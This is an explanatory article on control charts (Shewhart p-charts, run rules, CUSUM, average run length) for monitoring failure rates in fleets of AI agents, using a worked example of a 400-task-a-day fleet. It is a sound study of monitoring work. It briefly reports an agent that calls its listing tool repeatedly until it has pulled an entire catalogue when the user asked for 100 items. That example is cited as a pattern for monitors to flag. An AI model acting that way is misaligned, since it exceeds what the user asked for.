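# Control Charts for Populations of AI Agents: Shewhart Charts, CUSUM and the Stationary Baseline

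## Control charts and populations of AI agents

A control chart is a graph of repeated measurements of a process, with limits calculated from the process's past behaviour. People use it to judge whether a difference between today's figure and yesterday's reflects a change in the process or only its usual variation. Factories have used control charts for about a century, and hospitals and service firms use them too.

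An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools such as a web browser, a database or an e-mail account. It works through a task in many steps and often keeps a memory of earlier work. Companies run these agents in large numbers, often on the same underlying model, and want to know whether the whole population still behaves as it did last month.

Suppose a company runs a fleet of agents on routine office work and grades 400 finished tasks a day, each as a pass or a failure. In the past the agents have failed 10% of them, or 40 on an average day. If every task has the same 10% chance of failure and the results are independent, the daily failure rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the long-run rate through chance alone) of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. On Tuesday the graders count 52 failures, a rate of 13%, which is two standard errors above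 the usual level. A fleet that hadn't changed would still have a day this bad or worse about once a month.

The manager who sees Tuesday's figure can spend a week searching the logs for a fault that does not exist, or mistake a real fault for bad luck.

### Shewhart's answer

Engineers in the Bell telephone system met this problem in the 1920s. They had to bury amplifiers and other equipment underground, where failures were expensive to repair, so they had good reason to want uniform parts. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of the statistics handbook published by the US standards agency NIST, traces the control chart to a memorandum that Walter A. Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories issued on 16 May 1924. The memorandum was about a page long, and a simple diagram filled a third of it. Shewhart developed the idea at length in his 1931 book, *Economic Control of Quality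 of Manufactured Product*.

Shewhart separated two sources of variation. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter of an unchanged process, the sum of many small influences that are hardly worth tracing. Assignable-cause variation has a specific cause that someone could find and usually remove. In the fleet of agents, common causes include the mix of easy and hard tasks that arrives on a given day and the randomness in a language model's output. An expired password that locks the agents out of the invoice database is an assignable cause.

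Separating common-cause from assignable-cause variation matters because the wrong response can make a process worse. Bell's engineers already knew that constantly adjusting a process in reaction to bad results made its output more variable. Suppose a machine starts exactly on target, and each item deviates from the machine's setting by an independent random error with variance σ². After each item, the operator corrects the setting by the full amount of the miss. The setting is then off target by the last error, so the next item misses by the new error minus the old one, a difference with variance 2σ². The operator has doubled the variance by treating common-cause variation as if it had an assignable cause. A manager who rewrites the agents' instructions after every bad day runs a similar risk.

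Shewhart's chart replaces the operator's instinct with a rule. The user plots the measurement in time order, draws a centre line at the average for the unchanged process, and draws a limit on either side. The limits are usually three sigma from the centre line, where sigma is the standard deviation of the plotted figure when nothing has changed. For the fleet, sigma is 1.5 percentage points, so the limits are 5.5% and 14.5%. A point between the limits, such as Tuesday's 13%, counts as common-cause variation, and the user leaves the process alone. A point outside them is a reason to look for an assignable cause, though it does not prove that there is one.

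The average, spread and general shape of the scatter together form the baseline against which the user judges each new point. To estimate it in Phase I, the user calculates trial limits from past data, investigates the points outside them, discards those that do not belong to the baseline, and recalculates the limits. In Phase II, the monitoring phase, the user compares each new measurement, as it arrives, with the limits from Phase I.

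Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, argue that Phases I and II leave out work that comes before and after them. They add a Phase 0, in which the user decides what to measure and checks that the measurements are sound, and a Phase III, in which the user periodically re-examines the baseline and updates the limits. Most research deals with Phases I and II. Harold Dodge, a colleague of Shewhart's, reckoned that statistical quality control was 90% engineering and 10% statistics, and much of the engineering falls in the phases that get less attention. For agents, Phase 0 includes deciding what a grader should count as a failure. Phase III is more awkward, because somebody must decide when an old baseline no longer describes the fleet.

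### How often a chart gives an alarm

Any chart of this kind will eventually give a false alarm, and the user controls roughly how often by choosing where to put the limits. The standard measure is the average run length (ARL), the expected number of points until an alarm. A good chart has a large ARL when nothing has changed (ARL0) and a small ARL counted from the moment of a change (ARL1).

According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, Shewhart noted in 1939 that if the plotted figures are normally distributed and uncorrelated, a point from an unchanged process falls outside three-sigma limits with a probability of 0.003. More exactly, the probability is 0.0027, which gives an ARL0 of about 370 points. With one point a day, the manager of the fleet would investigate a false alarm about once a year. Two-sigma limits would detect real changes sooner but would also produce a false alarm about every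 22 days. These figures hold only if the baseline is correct and stays correct.

Shewhart's chart is used to test each point separately, so it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the fleet's failure rate rose to 11.5% and stayed there, the daily figure would still seldom exceed the 14.5% limit, even though the company would be seeing six more failures a day. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to address this problem. It adds up small deviations from the baseline and signals a change when their total is too large to attribute to chance.

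### What "in control" means

Practitioners call a process "in control" when its behavior matches its baseline. The phrase is easy to misread, especially in connection with AI, where "control" more often refers to people keeping a system from doing harm. NIST defines an in-control process as one that is predictable in a statistical sense, and its handbook has a separate page on what to do when a process is in control but unacceptable. "Out of control" means only that the user has rejected the assumption that the new data come from the same population as the data used to set the limits.

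A process can therefore be in control and dangerous. Suppose two of the fleet's 40 daily failures are usually cases of an agent sending a confidential file to the wrong customer. If this was already happening during Phase I, it is part of the baseline, and the chart will give no alarm however long it continues. The chart can also signal an improvement. If an engineer fixes a fault and the failure rate falls to 4%, the points drop below the lower limit of 5.5% and the chart signals at once. An alarm means only that the process has changed, and the user has to investigate whether it got better or worse.

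Quality engineers distinguish whether a process is good enough from whether it is stable. They assess the first, called process capability, by comparing the output of an in-control process with a specification, the range the customer will accept. If a company has promised its clients a failure rate of no more than 5%, a process with a steady 10% failure rate is in control but doesn't meet the specification. Engineers usually work on stability first, which is the difficult step with agents. NIST advises that a process must be stable before anyone can centre it on a target or reduce its spread.

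### How a population of agents changes

A factory process changes as tools wear and suppliers substitute materials, but its owner generally wants it to stay the same, and it mostly does between repairs. A population of agents has more ways to change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) defines a generative agent as a system whose behaviour can change when its context, tools, base model or environment changes.

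Memory is the source of change closest to what people ordinarily call learning. An agent that stores notes on past jobs and retrieves them for new ones may, after a month, handle a difficult supplier's invoices without trouble. It may also have stored a wrong account number, which it will retrieve repeatedly. Where agents exchange messages or share a store of notes, what one agent has learned can reach the others, including its mistakes. The results of different tasks are then no longer independent, and independence was one of the assumptions behind the 1.5-point standard error.

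When the developer of the underlying model releases a new version, by contrast, every agent that runs on it changes in the same hour, as if a factory had replaced all its machines at once. A change to a tool can have nearly as large an effect. If the company's search service starts to return dates in another format, agents that nobody has changed may begin to misfile documents.

The process on the chart is the agents together with the tasks they receive, so a change in either will move the points. Suppose people find that the agents handle invoices well and start sending them contracts. The failure rate climbs from 10% to 14%, even though the agents would do exactly as well as before on last month's invoices.

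A model update usually produces a shift, which is a sudden and lasting change of level, while memory and contact between agents tend to produce drift, which is gradual. The company wanted and paid for many of these changes. In a factory, an assignable cause is usually a problem to remove, though engineers sometimes find one that improves the product and keep it. For agents that learn, most assignable causes may be welcome, and a baseline estimated in January may lead to alarms in March because the agents have become better at their job. A population of agents that learns is not stationary, meaning that its probability law changes over time, but the error rates of the standard charts assume a stationary process.

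### Who charts agents today

Amazon Web Services' *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises operators to collect early production data over a representative period, work out each metric's normal variation and seasonal pattern, and then watch for departures with statistical process control charts or similar methods. It rates the risk of skipping this step as high. The advice covers AI systems in general and does not mention agents. It separates the baseline from the thresholds a system had to meet before release, as factory engineers separate stability from specification. It also lets operators take the baseline from training or validation data, which is a weakness because such a baseline describes the system on a prepared set of cases, and live work may differ from those cases from the first day.

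Google presented Agent Anomaly Detection, a product built specifically for agents, at its Cloud Next 26 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. By September 2026 it was in private preview. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of analysis. Fast statistical and machine-learning models flag unusual sessions in the agents' logs, a slower analysis examines those sessions and explains the result in plain language, and a last layer inspects individual tool calls. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. This produces no error and breaks no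 explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual and may merit a look.

Like a control chart, the first layer compares new behaviour with ordinary behaviour, but it is designed to flag odd sessions. The fleet's failure rate can rise from 10% to 13% through more of the ordinary failures, without any odd sessions. Detecting that rise requires counting failures across the population.

Many companies do not yet have a baseline for their AI agents. In a survey that the security firm Abnormal AI published in November 2026, 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agent activity (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*). Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, gives more of the results. About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at setting and maintaining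 such baselines, and only about one in seven gave a rating between those and "not at all effective". Roughly half reported keeping baselines for AI agents, compared with about 76% for user sign-ins. When asked where their organisations would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, 43% chose agents, more than three times the share that chose the next most common answer.

Abnormal AI sells behavioural security products, so it has an interest in reporting that companies struggle with this. Respondents were also rating their own employers, and a team that rates itself extremely effective may never have checked how often its alarms are false. Still, the practical difficulties in the survey are plausible. One software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, which makes the agent responsible very hard to audit. An agent that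 exists for half a minute leaves no history for estimating its own baseline, so the baseline has to come from the population it belongs to.

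## How a Shewhart chart works

A Shewhart chart gives an alarm whenever the plotted statistic falls outside the limits

μ₀ ± Lσ.

Here μ₀ and σ are the statistic's baseline mean and standard deviation, and L is the limit multiplier, usually 3.

### The chart for proportions

When every item either passes or fails, the user needs only the baseline failure rate f and the number of items n. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures among n independent items with the same chance of failing, then fixes the standard deviation. Engineers call the result a p-chart, for "proportion", and its limits are

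f ± 3√(f(1 − f)/n).

For the fleet of agents, this gives the familiar limits of 5.5% and 14.5%, or 22 and 58 failures a day. A working week might look like this:

| Day | Failures in 400 tasks | Failure rate | Distance from centre line | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 38 | 9.5% | −0.3 sigma | No |
| Tuesday | 52 | 13.0% | +2.0 sigma | No |
| Wednesday | 43 | 10.75% | +0.5 sigma | No |
| Thursday | 35 | 8.75% | −0.8 sigma | No |
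| Friday | 61 | 15.25% | +3.5 sigma | Yes |

Suppose an engineer checks the logs on Friday and finds that 20 of the failed tasks involve dates the agents misread, because the search service changed its date format overnight. That is an assignable cause, and the engineer can fix it. The chart also makes the cause easier to find, because the engineer can start with whatever was different on Friday.

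The limits depend on the number of tasks. If the fleet finishes only 100 tasks on Saturday, sigma doubles to 3 percentage points and the limits widen to 1% and 19%, so a rate of 15.25% would fall within them. Below 81 tasks a day, the formula puts the lower limit under zero. *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931) gives an example from a year of monthly inspection figures for one product, which averaged 1.09% defective. The upper limit was 2.50%, and the lower limit came out at −0.32%, which Shewhart replaced with zero. May's rate of 3.01% was above the upper limit, and engineers later found at least some of the causes behind the year's alarms. But a chart whose lower limit is zero cannot signal an improvement, because no failure rate can fall below zero.

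Rare failures make this worse. Suppose the company charts only misdirected confidential files, which average two a day. The upper limit is 6.2 cases, so seven or more trigger an alarm. An unchanged fleet would reach seven about once in 225 days. It would also have a day with no cases about once a week, so such a day is weak evidence that the fleet has improved. In *On 100 years of the Shewhart control chart*, an interview published by the statistical software maker JMP, the statisticians Bill Woodall and Annie Dudley recommend p-charts for pass/fail data but suggest charts based on the geometric distribution when failures are rare. Those charts track the number of items between failures.

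### Why the limits are at three sigma

Shewhart began his case for three-sigma limits with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. A common justification for the limits assumes a normal distribution instead. According to Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/z² of the values lie more than z standard deviations from the mean. The proof uses the fact that the variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean. If a share s of the values lie more than zσ away, they contribute more than s × z²σ² to that average. They cannot contribute more than the whole variance, so s must be less than 1/z². For z = 3 the bound is 1/9, or about 11%.

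A bound of 11% is too weak to justify the choice of limits, since it would allow a false alarm every nine points. Shewhart's main argument was economic. Narrow limits make a company pay for searches that find nothing, while wide limits let real faults go undetected. In principle the best compromise differs for each measurement, but a manufacturer rarely knows the distribution or the costs well enough to calculate it, and Shewhart wanted one value that would work for nearly all of them. Experience suggested that a multiple of three standard deviations "seems to be an acceptable economic value".

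The familiar false-alarm probability of 0.0027 depends on the normal distribution. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, treated it as secondary until a process had stabilized. He also warned against confusing his limits with a test of statistical significance, whose error rate is deduced from its assumptions. He justified the limits by experience, reporting that when engineers looked for the cause of a point outside them, they almost always found one, until they had removed most of the causes.

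Shewhart also defined an assignable cause in economic terms, as one that people can find by experiment without spending more than the discovery is worth. The same fault can therefore be assignable at one company but not at another. If a company keeps complete logs of its agents' tool calls, an engineer may trace a misread date in an hour. Without the logs, the search may cost more than the failures do.

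Users can set L to a value other than 3. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course tells students that there is nothing magic about 3 and that the choice depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A company whose agents make payments might prefer 2.5 sigma and accept a false alarm about every 80 points. When the statistic has a heavily skewed distribution, Zwetsloot and colleagues advise setting the limits at percentiles of that distribution instead.

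### How long an alarm takes

Suppose each point has the same probability p of falling outside the limits, independently of the others. The user plots one point. With probability p the chart gives an alarm and the run is over. With probability 1 − p it does not, and the user is back in the starting position, with a full average run length still to come. Therefore

ARL = 1 + (1 − p) × ARL, which gives ARL = 1/p.

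With p at 0.0027, this gives the ARL0 of about 370 points.

The time to the first false alarm varies widely around its average. If each point has probability p of giving a false alarm, the probability of getting through m points without one is (1 − p) to the power m. With one point a day, about one user in ten would have a false alarm within the first 39 days, and about half would have one within 256 days. More than a third would still have had none after 370 days. A false alarm in the first month is therefore weak evidence that the limits are in the wrong place.

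For the fleet, the ARL0 of 370 days is an approximation, because a count of failures is not exactly normal. If the tasks are independent, the binomial distribution gives a false-alarm probability of about 0.0022 and an ARL0 of about 464 days. About four in five of those false alarms would be for too many failures.

The same formula gives the delay after a change. If the mean rises by one sigma, a point crosses the upper limit when it lands more than two sigma above the new mean. The probability of this is 0.023, so the ARL is about 44 points. After a rise of three sigma, the new mean is on the limit, half of all points fall beyond it, and the ARL is 2. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart* gives the example of a car-engine thermostat whose mean temperature rises from 104 °C to 110 °C, about 0.6 sigma. A three-sigma chart would need 119 readings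 on average to signal the change.

A one-sigma shift in the fleet raises the failure rate from 10% to 11.5%, which means six extra failures a day. Over a 44-day delay, these add up to about 260. The exact binomial delay is shorter, about 36 days, because a proportion becomes more variable as it rises towards 50%.

The delays come from the step in the derivation that puts the user "back in the starting position" after every quiet day. Suppose the fleet has 50 failures, or 12.5%, on each of five days in a row. An unchanged fleet would have 50 or more failures on about 6% of days, and the chance of five such days in a row is less than one in a million. But all five points are inside the limits, so the chart gives no alarm.

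### Choosing what goes into a point

Putting more tasks into each point can make the chart more sensitive. If the company plots one point a week, each point covers 2,800 tasks, sigma falls to 0.57 percentage points, and the limits tighten to 8.3% and 11.7%. A lasting rise to 11.5% would then give an alarm after about three weekly points, or roughly 19 days, instead of 44. But the weekly chart would miss Friday's fault if it lasted only a day. Its 21 extra failures would raise the week's rate by 0.75 percentage points, less than half the distance to the limit. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the same trade-off for industrial data, where combining measurements over time removes noise but also loses information.

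Shewhart's principle for choosing the groups is called rational subgrouping. The user forms the groups so that an assignable cause produces differences between them, not just more scatter within them. Shewhart demonstrated this with 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of insulating material. When he averaged them in groups of four, in the order of production, several of the 51 averages fell outside the limits, and engineers found and removed the causes. He then wrote the same 204 numbers on chips, mixed them in a bowl and drew them out. The chart of the shuffled numbers gave no alarm. Dividing the original series into two groups of 102 also hid the changes, because each group averaged over too many of them.

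The grouping affects the limits as well as the points. Shewhart calculated a standard deviation of 465 from all 204 measurements, but only 328 from the scatter within the groups of four. The larger figure includes the changes that the user hopes to detect, and it would have made the limits about 40% wider. Woodall and Dudley also recommend, in the JMP interview, setting the limits from the variation within samples. Groups of one would respond fastest to a change, but they have no internal scatter from which to estimate the limits. Shewhart settled on four as a practical compromise for cases where the user knows of no better way to divide the data.

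Agents' results can be grouped by kind of task as well as by period of time. Suppose the fleet uses ten tools on 40 tasks each, and one tool breaks, raising the failure rate on its tasks from 10% to 40%. The fleet would then have about 36 failures on the other tasks and 16 on these, for a total of 52, the same as on Tuesday, when the chart gave no alarm. A separate chart for the broken tool would give an alarm, because its upper limit would be 24%, far below the tool's 40% failure rate.

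Ten charts also produce more false alarms than one. With only 40 tasks per point, each chart would give a false alarm about every 200 days, and the ten together about every 20. Bzik, writing for the standards organisation ASTM International, suggests limits wider than three sigma for individual charts that a company keeps alongside a combined one. If each tool's chart gave an alarm only at 12 or more failures out of 40, instead of 10 or more, the ten charts together would average about 260 days between false alarms and would still detect a tool with 16 failures.

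### Run rules

A user can also keep the points as they are and look at several together. Shewhart noticed that a chart sometimes suggested a trend or a cycle while every point was still inside the limits, but in 1939 he thought it was not feasible to give a definite rule for such patterns. He proposed additional tests two years later, according to Klein (2000), in *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart*. The best-known set comes from a 1956 handbook by Western Electric, the Bell system's manufacturing company. SQC Online's *Western Electric Company (WECO) Rules* lists three patterns that supplement the three-sigma limits:

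- two of the last three points lie more than two sigma from the centre line, on the same side;
- four of the last five points lie more than one sigma from it, on the same side;
- eight points in a row lie on the same side.

The eight-point rule, which signals when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the centre line, detects a one-sigma rise sooner than the three-sigma limits alone. After such a rise, 84% of points fall above the line, and the rule takes about 19 points on average to signal, compared with 44 for the limits. When nothing has changed, a point is equally likely to fall above or below the line, and the average wait for a false alarm from the rule is 2⁸ − 1, or 255 points.

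But each rule also adds false alarms. The formula ARL = 1/p no longer applies, because the chance of an alarm today depends on where the last few points fell. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (Champ and Woodall, 1987) instead calculates the ARL with Markov chains, which track the probabilities of moving from one pattern of recent points to another. Using all three rules with the three-sigma limits lowers the ARL0 from 370 to about 92, so the fleet's manager would investigate a false alarm about every three months instead of once a year.

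Some users accept that. Klein describes a factory that found three extra rules awkward to use and replaced them with a single rule that signals an alarm after two successive points beyond 1.5 sigma. The factory chose that limit to give roughly the same ARL0, and its engineers did not report that false alarms were a problem.

Klein's own proposal keeps the ARL0 at 370 and drops the three-sigma rule altogether. The chart gives an alarm only when two successive points fall beyond the same limit. Let q be the probability that a point from an unchanged process falls above the upper limit, and suppose it is equally likely to fall below the lower one. Let A be the expected number of points from a fresh start, and B the expected number when the last point was beyond a limit. Then

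A = 1 + (1 − 2q)A + 2qB,

B = 1 + (1 − 2q)A + qB.

The equations differ in their last term because, after a point falls beyond one limit, another beyond the same limit ends the run. Solving them gives A = (1 + q)/(2q²). For A to equal 370, q must be 0.037, which puts the limits at 1.78 sigma. This chart detects a one-sigma shift in 26 points on average instead of 44, with no increase in false alarms.

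However, it misses isolated faults, because a single point can never give an alarm. If the agents failed every task on Friday and an engineer repaired the date format that evening, the chart would give no alarm. The plain Shewhart chart works best on such faults. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend it for large shifts (more than three standard errors) and for causes that produce a single outlying point. If a model update doubled the fleet's failure rate to 20%, this chart would almost certainly give an alarm on the first day.

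A gradual change is much harder for the chart to detect. Suppose the agents' stored notes fill with errors and the failure rate climbs by 0.1 percentage points a day. The chart has only an even chance of giving an alarm within 25 days, and by then the failure rate has reached 12.5%.

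## How a CUSUM chart works

A CUSUM chart carries a running total from one point to the next, so that several moderately bad days count together. The user first converts each figure to a standardised deviation z, its distance from the baseline mean in sigmas. The fleet's baseline is 40 failures a day with a sigma of 6 failures, so a day with 52 failures has z = (52 − 40)/6 = 2. The rule that Page published in 1954 then updates the total C:

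C = max(0, previous C + z − k).

The total starts at zero, and the chart gives an alarm when C exceeds h. The reference value k is the amount the user subtracts at every step, and the decision interval h is the level at which the chart signals. Both are in sigmas, and k = 0.5 with h = 5 is a common choice. A second total detects decreases in the same way, with the sign of z reversed:

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − z − k).

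### Ten days by hand

For the fleet, k is 3 failures and h is 30 failures. Each day, the upper total changes by the number of failures minus 43, and the lower total changes by 37 minus the number of failures. Neither total can fall below zero.

Suppose the failure rate is at its usual 10% for four days, then rises by one sigma to 11.5% on the first Friday and stays there.

| Day | Failures | z | Upper total C | Lower total C⁻ | Alarm |
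|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 38 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Tuesday | 52 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | No |
| Wednesday | 43 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | No |
| Thursday | 35 | −0.83 | 0.17 | 0.33 | No |
| Friday | 47 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0 | No |
| Monday | 51 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 0 | No |
| Tuesday | 44 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 | No |
| Wednesday | 53 | 2.17 | 4.00 | 0 | No |
| Thursday | 45 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 0 | No |
| Friday | 50 | 1.67 | 5.50 | 0 | Yes |

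The CUSUM chart gives an alarm on the sixth day after the change. The daily number of failures never comes near the Shewhart limit of 58, and none of the three Western Electric patterns appears.

The totals also give a rough date for the change. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) puts it at the first point after the total was last at zero, which here is the first Tuesday. That is three days too early, because Tuesday's 52 failures were bad luck and the total had not quite returned to zero when the real change came. The date is therefore a starting point for an engineer searching the logs. The average of the results since that date gives an estimate of the new failure rate, here 46.7 failures a day, which is close to the true 46.

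### Why k is half the shift

Page's rule follows from asking how much more probable a result is after a change than before it. Suppose z has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 before the change and δ after it. The probability density at z is proportional to exp(−z²/2) before the change and to exp(−(z − δ)²/2) after it. The logarithm of the ratio of the second to the first, called the log-likelihood ratio, is

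z²/2 − (z − δ)²/2 = δ(z − δ/2).

If the results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. Dividing each day's logarithm by the constant δ leaves z − δ/2, which is Page's z − k with k = δ/2. A chart with k = 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one sigma.

The reference value is also the point where the two densities are equal. A day with 43 failures fits a rate of 10% and a rate of 11.5% equally well, so it doesn't change the total. The average contribution is −δ/2 before the change, which keeps the total near zero, and +δ/2 afterward, which makes the total climb.

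The derivation also gives h a meaning. When C passes 5 with δ = 1, the log-likelihood ratio has passed 5, so the results since C was last at zero are at least e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under the one-sigma shift as under the baseline. This ratio is not the odds of a real change, because the calculation in effect selects the best-fitting starting date from all possible ones, and an unchanged process will occasionally produce a stretch that fits a change very well.

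Failure counts are binomial, not normal, but this hardly changes k for the fleet. With failure rates of 10% and 11.5%, the binomial log-likelihood ratio gives a daily reference value of 42.9 failures instead of 43.

For rare failures, it is better to base the chart on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The misdirected confidential files, for example, average two a day. By the formula Bourazas gives, a chart for detecting a fall to one a day should use a reference of (2 − 1)/(ln 2 − ln 1) = 1.44 cases. Each day without a case then adds 1.44 to the lower total, so a run of such days can signal the improvement that the Shewhart chart misses. The user must calculate h separately for a Poisson CUSUM, and only certain values of ARL0 are available because the counts are whole numbers.

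### Wald's test and the reset at zero

The sum of log-likelihood ratios comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test lets an inspector choose between two hypotheses without fixing the sample size in advance. The inspector adds up the log-likelihood ratios as results arrive, accepts one hypothesis if the sum reaches an upper limit, and accepts the other if it reaches a lower limit.

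A test that stops once it reaches a conclusion works for a batch of goods that someone will either accept or reject. But someone monitoring a process cannot stop after concluding that nothing has changed, because a change may come tomorrow. Page therefore restarted the test each time it ended in favour of no change. He set the lower limit at zero by intuition, and mathematicians later proved that this was the best choice, according to *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook by Basseville and Nikiforov.

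Without the reset, a long good record would delay the detection of a later fault. The sum for an unchanged fleet would fall by half a sigma a day on average, reaching about −50 after 100 days. A one-sigma rise would then add half a sigma a day, so the sum would take about 110 days to reach 5.

Some AI agents have this problem in how they manage their memories. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store the answer to a long chain of reasoning and reuse it, which goes wrong when the underlying facts change. Two published systems, ExpeL and ACE, decide whether to keep a stored item by counting votes for and against it, with no cap on the credit it can build up. The paper tested counters of this kind on questions about a knowledge base while editing its facts. At the end, about half of 156 outdated memories were still in use, compared with 2% under a CUSUM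 based on likelihood ratios.

### How quickly the chart reacts

The table compares the ARLs of a Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits and a two-sided CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The figures come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, and from JMP.

| Shift | Fleet's failure rate | Shewhart ARL | CUSUM ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 370 | 465 |
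| 0.25 sigma | 10.4% | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 sigma | 10.75% | 155 | 38 |
| 1 sigma | 11.5% | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 sigma | 13% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 sigma | 13.75% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 sigma | 14.5% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 sigma | 16% | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM chart detects small shifts much faster than the Shewhart chart, even though it gives fewer false alarms. After a one-sigma rise, the fleet would accumulate about 62 extra failures before the CUSUM alarm, compared with about 260 before the Shewhart alarm. But the CUSUM chart reacts to an error in the baseline as it would to a real shift. If the company has set the baseline a quarter of a sigma too low, the chart will give a false alarm about every 139 days, even if the fleet hasn't changed.

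The Shewhart chart is faster at detecting shifts above about 2.5 sigma. The date-format fault caused 61 failures on a single Friday, which was outside the Shewhart limits but would add only 18 failures to a CUSUM that needs more than 30 for an alarm. If an engineer repaired the fault that evening, the CUSUM chart would probably give no alarm. Bourazas points out that the upper half of a Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0. Since k is half the shift that a CUSUM is designed to detect, this one is ideal for a shift of six sigma, which for the fleet means a failure rate of 19%.

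Many users therefore run both charts together. The fleet's manager would get a false alarm about every 206 days if the two charts gave them independently. The real interval is somewhat longer, since the same bad day can set off both. Moving the Shewhart limits out to 3.5 sigma brings the interval back to about 380 days, but the 61 failures would then lie exactly on the limit.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots an average of all the results so far, with less weight on older results. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest result and the same ARL0 of 465, it detects a one-sigma shift in 10.4 points on average, the same as the CUSUM, and a three-sigma shift in 2.4, slightly sooner than the CUSUM.

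The ARLs in the table assume that the CUSUM starts from zero. After a repair, a user may want a more sensitive chart for a while in case the repair has failed. In 1982 Lucas and Crosier proposed starting both totals at h/2 instead of at zero. This head start cuts the average delay for a one-sigma shift from 10.4 points to 6.35, while the ARL0 falls only from 465 to 430.

### Siegmund's approximation

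The formula ARL = 1/p does not work for a CUSUM, because the chance of an alarm tomorrow depends on today's total. Software solves an integral equation numerically, but an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund is accurate enough to use by hand. For a one-sided chart,

ARL ≈ (e^(2ab) − 2ab − 1)/(2a²),

where a is k minus the actual shift and b is h + 1.166. The added 1.166 allows for the fact that the total moves in jumps and usually overshoots a boundary instead of landing on it.

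With no shift, a is 0.5 and b is 6.166, so 2ab is also 6.166 and its exponential is about 476.3. The formula then gives (476.3 − 6.2 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 points, for the upper total. The lower total has the same ARL. The two alarm rates add, so the ARL of the two-sided chart is 1/(1/938 + 1/938), or about 469, compared with 465 in the table.

After an upward shift of one sigma, a is −0.5 and 2ab is −6.166. The exponential term is then about 0.002, so the ARL is (0.002 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5 = 10.3 points, compared with 10.4 in the table. The lower total makes no practical difference because its ARL is now in the tens of millions.

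### When the shift is smaller than planned

A CUSUM chart is optimal only for the size of shift it is designed to detect. A chart with k = 0.5, for example, suits a one-sigma shift. Users seldom know in advance how large a change will be. *Change Detection Algorithms* lists several ways to choose the target: the smallest shift that matters, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if it went undetected.

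If the actual shift is larger than k, the total climbs steadily. If the shift is exactly k, the total tends neither to rise nor to fall, and it reaches h only through random variation. Siegmund's formula then reduces to b², which gives an average of 38 points before an alarm for a half-sigma shift. If the shift is smaller than k, the total still tends to fall, and an alarm requires a chance run of high values, much as a false alarm does. Such a run is more likely than it would be with no shift, so the chart will still signal eventually.

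Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection, especially of shifts much smaller than planned. By Siegmund's approximation, raising h from 5 to 6 lengthens the ARL0 from about 470 days to about 1,290. The detection delay grows from 10 days to 12 for a one-sigma shift, from 38 to 51 for a half-sigma shift, and from 140 to 250 for a quarter-sigma shift.

A user can lower k to detect smaller shifts sooner, but must then raise h to keep the same ARL0. For example, a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5.07 and a chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8.59 both have an ARL0 of 500 days. The second detects a quarter-sigma shift in about 95 days instead of 146, and a half-sigma shift in 31 instead of 39, but it takes 12 days instead of 10.5 to detect a one-sigma shift. In the fleet, a one-sigma shift causes six extra failures a day, so this delay adds about ten failures.

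A gradual change starts out smaller than k and grows past it. Suppose errors in the agents' notes raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points a day. The rate takes seven and a half days to rise by k, or half a sigma, and until then the total tends to fall. If the observed rate matched the expected rate exactly on every later day, the total would pass 5 on the 20th day, when the rate is 12%. Chance variation usually makes the alarm come slightly earlier. The Shewhart chart reaches a 50% chance of an alarm only by the 25th day.

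A rule that nobody designed as a CUSUM can also have a badly chosen k. Zhou and colleagues consider a counter that adds one point when a stored memory gives a wrong answer, subtracts one when it gives a right answer, and never goes below zero. This is a CUSUM chart, and each counter of this kind is optimal for detecting one particular change in the failure rate. If a sound memory fails 5% of the time, the counter that weights right and wrong answers equally is optimal for detecting a rise to 95%.

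An edit to the facts may well spoil only some of the answers. If the failure rate rises to 25%, a counter that gives failures and successes equal weight falls by half a point per use on average. By the log-likelihood ratio, a failure should count for about seven successes. With those weights, the counter gains an average of one point per use after the change. It detects the change in 41 uses, with one false alarm in about 160,000 uses of a sound memory. With equal weights, detection takes 5.7 times as long at the same rate of false alarms.

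### In what sense the chart is optimal

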